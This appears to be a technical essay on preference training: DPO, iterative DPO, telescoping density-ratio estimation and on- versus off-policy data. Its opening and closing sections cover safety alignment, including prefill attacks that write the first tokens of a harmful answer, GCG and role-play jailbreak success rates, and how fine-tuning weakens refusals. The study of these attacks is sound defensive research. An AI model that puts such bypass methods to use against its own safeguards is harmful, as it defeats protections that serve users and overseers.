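A small dataset might teach a model to begin with a refusal without changing what it does later in a response. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues) compared an aligned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters to its base model, token by token, on responses to harmful requests. The KL divergence between the two models was about 1.8 nats at the start and about 0.5 nats by the twentieth token. When an attacker wrote the first four tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned model continued it 47.5% of the time.

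Bach and colleagues attribute this pattern to weaker training gradients at later tokens. But even perfect training can concentrate the change at the start. In the two-response example, suppose the first word determines whether the response is a refusal. The ideal policy at β = 1 refuses 80% of the time, compared with 50% for the reference model. All of its KL divergence, 0.193 nats, comes from that word, because the two models continue identically after it. A decline in KL across tokens is therefore weak evidence that training was incomplete.

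The attack is better evidence of a gap in the data. In ordinary safety pairs, each response is either a refusal or a harmful answer from the start, so the training data contain no responses that start badly and then recover. More of these pairs would not fill the gap, but a few examples of another kind might. Bach and colleagues used 330 harmful instruction–response pairs to suppress tokens that were more likely under the base model than under the aligned model, along with math problems to preserve general ability. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this reduced the success rate of prefilled openings from 23% to 0.5%, and that of GCG attacks from 51% to 0.4%.

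So a small dataset can produce a deep change, and the change in a chat model can still be shallow after full training. But Bach and colleagues didn't vary dataset size, so their results don't show whether smaller datasets generally produce shallower changes.

Later fine-tuning can also weaken safety training. When Guan and colleagues fine-tuned their three DPO models on 20,000 harmless instructions, the average success rate of a role-play jailbreak rose from 2.7% to 43.6%. The same fine-tuning raised it from 41.1% to 73.5% in models without DPO, so the DPO models kept some of their protection.

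### The density chasm

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call the failure in the normal-distribution example the density-chasm problem. A classifier separates two distant distributions almost perfectly but estimates their ratio badly. In their experiments, the problem typically appeared when the KL divergence exceeded about 20 nats, but it also appeared at about 13 nats in a test on two normal distributions with the same center, one a million times narrower than the other. The classifier in that test had one adjustable parameter, and a grid search found its best value for the sample. Even with 10,000 samples, the estimated ratio was far off, and exponential increases in sample size reduced the error only linearly.

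Their solution is to split the large ratio into a chain of small ones:

p₀/p_m = (p₀/p₁)·(p₁/p₂)·…·(p_(m−1)/p_m).

The intermediate distributions are called waymarks. Rhodes and colleagues sample from them by blending samples from the two original distributions, then train a classifier for each neighboring pair and multiply the estimated ratios. In the example with means 6 apart, five evenly spaced waymarks put neighboring means 1 apart. Each neighboring pair then has a KL divergence of 0.5 nats, and even the best possible classifier is wrong 31% of the time, so the samples overlap enough to estimate the ratio.

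This let Rhodes and colleagues accurately estimate mutual information of more than 30 nats. One weakness is that each classifier is trained on samples from its own part of the chain but must then score samples from anywhere. This mismatch caused no trouble in their experiments, possibly because the classifiers shared most of their parameters.

### Iterative DPO

Iterative DPO is like online DPO, but it collects and labels new responses in rounds instead of at every step. Usually the current policy also becomes the next reference model. After T rounds, the total change is a product of smaller ones:

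π_T/π₀ = (π_T/π_(T−1))·…·(π₁/π₀).

This has the same form as telescoping estimation, with the intermediate policies as waymarks. The parallel is inferred here from the two formulas and is not a published result.

If the reward stays the same and every round reaches its optimum, the policy after T rounds is proportional to π₀·exp(T·r/β). Ten rounds at β = 1 therefore lead to the same ideal policy as one round at β = 0.1. The 22-nat shift in log-odds from the earlier example becomes ten shifts of 2.2 nats.

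An example shows how much this can reduce the data needed. Suppose a perfect response has 20 independent features, and the reference model gets each right half the time. Each feature is worth a reward of ln 3, so at β = 1 every round triples the odds of getting each feature right. The last column gives each new policy's coverage coefficient relative to the previous policy, which supplied the responses.

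| Round | Each feature right (%) | All 20 right (%) | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 0.0001 | – |
| 1 | 75 | 0.3 | 87 |
| 2 | 90 | 12 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 96.4 | 48 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 98.8 | 78 | 1.4 |

Going from the starting policy to the final policy in one step has a coefficient of about 640,000, while the coefficients for the four separate rounds add up to about 100. A learner that correctly models the reward as a sum of features could need far less data for the single step. Rounds help because raters see new kinds of response as they appear and can correct mistakes.

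The parallel is limited in an important way, because telescoping starts with samples from both ends, while iterative DPO starts with samples only from the initial model and must reach the other end by sampling from its own models. If only one response in a million is perfect and partly correct responses get no credit, the first round and later rounds will probably all miss it.

Saturation is another reason to update the reference model. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) argues that when a preferred response is extremely unlikely under a fixed reference model, the margin can become very large and the gradient can vanish. For example, at β = 0.1, raising the response's probability from e^(−100) to e^(−50) gives it an implicit reward of 5. If the rejected response's probability has not changed, the pair's gradient weight is then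 below 1% of its maximum, even though the model still almost never gives the preferred response. Making the current policy the reference model resets the margin to zero and the pair's weight to half its maximum.

In experiments on math problems, *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) found that updating the reference model gave much better results than keeping it fixed, although the responses quickly became less diverse. Updating the reference also removes the constraint that keeps the trained model close to the original one. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that errors from noisy preferences then carry over into later rounds and may grow.

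New responses are more useful than repeated training on old ones. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found no significant gain after the first epoch on a fixed set of pairs, whereas new rounds of responses kept improving the model. But the gains shrink over successive rounds. In *Sail into the Headwind* (2024), three rounds of iterative DPO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 33.4% to 40.0%, then 42.2%, then 42.4%. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) suggests that one cause is that fewer problems are at a useful level of difficulty as the model improves. Introducing new problems in each round led to steady gains.

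### The model's own responses or another model's

Iterative DPO changes several things at once, so its success doesn't show that a model learns best from its own responses. Stricter comparisons keep the loss and the judge fixed and vary only the source of the responses. On-policy pairs come from the model being trained or its starting checkpoint, and off-policy pairs come from other models or people.

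In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models for two rounds and used the same model to label both kinds of pairs. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct (%) | Zephyr-7B (%) | Phi-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Off-policy | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
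| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |

On-policy data worked better than off-policy data for Llama-3 but worse for Phi-2, the smallest and weakest of the three models. Zephyr did better with off-policy data in the first round and with on-policy data in the second. Sun and colleagues propose that models need diverse responses first and high-quality ones later. Coverage suggests a similar explanation, that a weak model learns little from comparisons between its own responses because few of them are good. After it has learned from better responses, it can learn more from comparisons between its own.

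*InCo-DPO* (2025) found the same pattern with a much stronger source. Pairs from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model improved a lightly trained Mistral model more than its own responses did, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it improved more with their own responses. In *CroCo* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model gained at most 1.7 points, and often nothing, from training on a 3-billion-parameter model's responses, but did better with its own. The paper attributes the gap to which model wrote the responses rather than to their quality.

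Whether on-policy or off-policy data works better also depends on the task. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) found that on-policy data improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's win rate by 5.7 points more than off-policy data on math and 7.0 points more on coding, but by 2.9 points less on creative writing and 3.3 points less on personal recommendations. Overall, on-policy and off-policy data gave nearly equal win rates, 27.3% and 27.9%, while an equal mixture reached 29.4% with the same number of pairs. On Tulu-3-8B-SFT, the mixture reached 20.6%, compared with 15.2% for on-policy data and 14.2% for off-policy data.

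In safety training, the source made a much larger difference. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters using DPO and the same 10,000 prompts, but different responses. They tried to jailbreak each model with 100 harmful requests. The table shows averages over the six models. The third column counts responses that GPT-4o rated as harmful as possible, and the fourth counts responses without a stock refusal phrase.

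| Preferred response | Rejected response | Harmful (%) | No refusal phrase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by people, from the original dataset | Model's own | 57 | 86 |
| From GPT-4o | Model's own | 54 | 77 |
| From a larger model | Model's own | 55 | 85 |
| Best from six similar models | Worst from the same six | 28 | 63 |
| Best from 11 models | Worst from the same 11 | 22 | 36 |
| Original human-labeled pairs | Original human-labeled pairs | 26 | 74 |
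| Model's own best | Model's own worst | 14 | 54 |

Using only the model's own responses (on-policy data) gave the fewest harmful answers for all six models. But by the refusal-phrase measure, the pool of responses from 11 models did as well or better every time, so the advantage of on-policy data over a varied pool depends on the measure. Pairs that set a stronger model's answer against the model's own failed much more clearly. All these sources gave similar results on general benchmarks.

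With GPT-4o's answers as the preferred responses, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a simple classifier could separate preferred from rejected responses almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues think those pairs failed because the models learned superficial differences instead of safety. Matching the responses' length and relevance and removing formatting artifacts did not solve the problem, so they could not identify which differences were responsible.

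This resembles the density chasm, but easy separation cannot fully explain it, because pairs of one safe and one unsafe response are also easy to separate and gave Guan and colleagues their best results. The most obvious difference in those pairs is probably safety. But when GPT-4o writes every preferred response and the model in training writes every rejected one, the author's style predicts the label perfectly, and the model can reduce the loss by imitating GPT-4o's style without becoming safer. More pairs of this kind would have the same flaw.
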